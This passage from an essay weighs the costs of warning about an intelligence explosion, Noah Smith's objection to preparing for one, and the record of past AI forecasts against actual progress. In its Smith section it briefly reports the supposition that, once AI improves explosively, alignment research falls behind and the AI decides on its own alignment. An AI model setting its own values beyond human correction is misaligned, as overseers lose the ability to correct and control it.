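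Present problems may also get less attention. The experiments on news readers found no large distraction, but they couldn't measure the effect on a ministry's work. If a ministry employs ten AI specialists and puts eight of them on superintelligence, two are left to deal with biased software and fraud. A student who gives up a medical degree because of a forecast that AI will replace doctors by 2028 may also lose years if the forecast is wrong.

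Repeated alarms can also wear people out. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* recalls that in 2023 well-known figures called for a six-month pause in AI research, and hundreds of researchers signed a warning about extinction. When OpenAI released GPT-5 more than two years later, *New Scientist* took its modest gains as a sign that progress was slowing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expert opinion swung from great excitement in early 2025 to scepticism later that year, and back to excitement in early 2026.

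Even perfectly calibrated forecasters can seem to raise false alarms. If they give each of five dangers a 20% chance, on average four won't happen, and the public may remember those four as mistakes. Forecasters can reduce this risk by stating the probability clearly and saying beforehand what would count against their forecast. For example, if AI hasn't taken over by 2028, a forecast that it would do so by 2027 will have been proven wrong, but a forecast that gave it a one-in-five chance will not.

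The decision example can include these costs. Suppose that a measure has a 1% chance of setting off a race that does 2,000 units of damage. This raises its expected cost from 10 units to 30, so the last column of the table applies. A measure that prevents 1% of the loss is now worth taking only if the chance of an explosion is above 30%. The danger of a race is therefore a strong reason to avoid measures that announce a national contest, but it barely affects the case for a vaccine factory.

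### Noah Smith's objection

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, argued in November 2026 that the debate about an intelligence explosion may matter little in practice. He accepts that an explosion would be extremely important, but he thinks that if one is possible, it will happen, and people can do little about how it turns out. Halving the rate of AI progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, which would give people a few more years of ordinary life. Smith thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and that frightened governments could manage a slowdown but not a halt. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as AI starts to improve explosively, after which the AI would decide on its own alignment.

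Smith places preparation in the top row of the table, where it prevents so little that it is never worthwhile. This is a better objection than saying that an explosion is improbable, because it would hold even if an explosion were certain. But he considers only whether a slowdown can prevent the explosion or make it safe. Two to five years would be enough time to pass a reporting law, build vaccine factories and negotiate at least a limited treaty. A slowdown that continued during the explosion would help even more, since at half speed the 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation would become almost three years. Smith doubts that anyone could enforce such a slowdown, and he may be right.

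He also argues that steady progress may be hard to distinguish from an explosion. Nobody counts AI's leap in mathematics since 2023 as an intelligence explosion. Smith expects AI improving at the same steady rate to surpass people in most fields fairly soon. He adds that even a technology that improves smoothly often changes an industry abruptly once it becomes useful enough, as electricity did in factories.

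Smith is probably right that the speed of change matters more than the label. If so, the case for preparation is stronger, because p in the example should be the chance of very rapid change by any route, which is higher than the chance of an explosion alone. The debate about r still matters for estimating how much time there is, since a union or a vaccine programme would plan differently for 18 months than for ten years.

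### The record of forecasts and dismissals

People who predicted thinking machines have often been wrong about the date. Good's forecast for the twentieth century failed. Vinge knew of this problem in 1993, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge committed himself to the period from 2005 to 2030 so that his prediction would not always be thirty years away. That period has four years left, and Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 are also still open.

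More modest predictions have failed too. *Overly optimistic AI claims* (McCreary, 2026) lists Musk's 2015 statement that fully self-driving cars were probably less than two years away. Even Rodney Brooks, famous for his caution, predicted in 2008 that robots would be doing household chores by the mid-2010s.

The recent forecasts that alarmed people most have done better than this, though not perfectly. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had reached about 65% of the pace in its scenario. At that pace, something it expected in two years would take about three. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) found three of his main predictions on track, four undecided, and one clearly wrong, which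 was that open models would fade away. Some forecasters have instead underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast of the length of software tasks AI could handle already looked too low by early March.

Predictions that progress would stop have a worse recent record. Many followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, observed that companies were gaining less and less from larger models and more training text. The technology critic Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, wrote that the new model had amazed nobody. In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm argued that current language models had reached "peak GenAI" and that more chips and data centres would not lead to AGI. The magazine *n+1* forecast a stall and predicted that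 the AI bubble would burst. Three stronger models, Gemini 3, GPT 5.1 and Opus 4.5, followed within weeks, according to Transformer.

Newport's observation was reasonable, but it concerned one method of improving AI, and companies found others. Noahpinion notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The financial part of *n+1*'s prediction could still come true.

A fairer test compares forecasts that people made in advance about the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every human job by 2030, so they were far more excited about AI than most people. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

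| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Real software problems fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking puzzles solved | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

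The forecasters predicted the test results well, but their revenue forecasts for the companies were only about half the actual figure, and they expected more public concern than there was. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The forecasters were volunteers who came mostly through a newsletter and posts on X, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

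Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, a less enthusiastic group, also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had been resolved by September 2025. On four tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters expected machines to remove about 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. A general expectation of slow technological progress therefore doesn't explain why the forecasters underestimated AI.

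A simple rule that extended current trends did better than the individual forecasters. That counts against people who expected AI to stall, but it only weakly supports an intelligence explosion, in which progress would be faster than the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant relationship between how accurate participants were and how worried they were about long-term dangers, so a good record of predicting next year's test scores does little to show whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.
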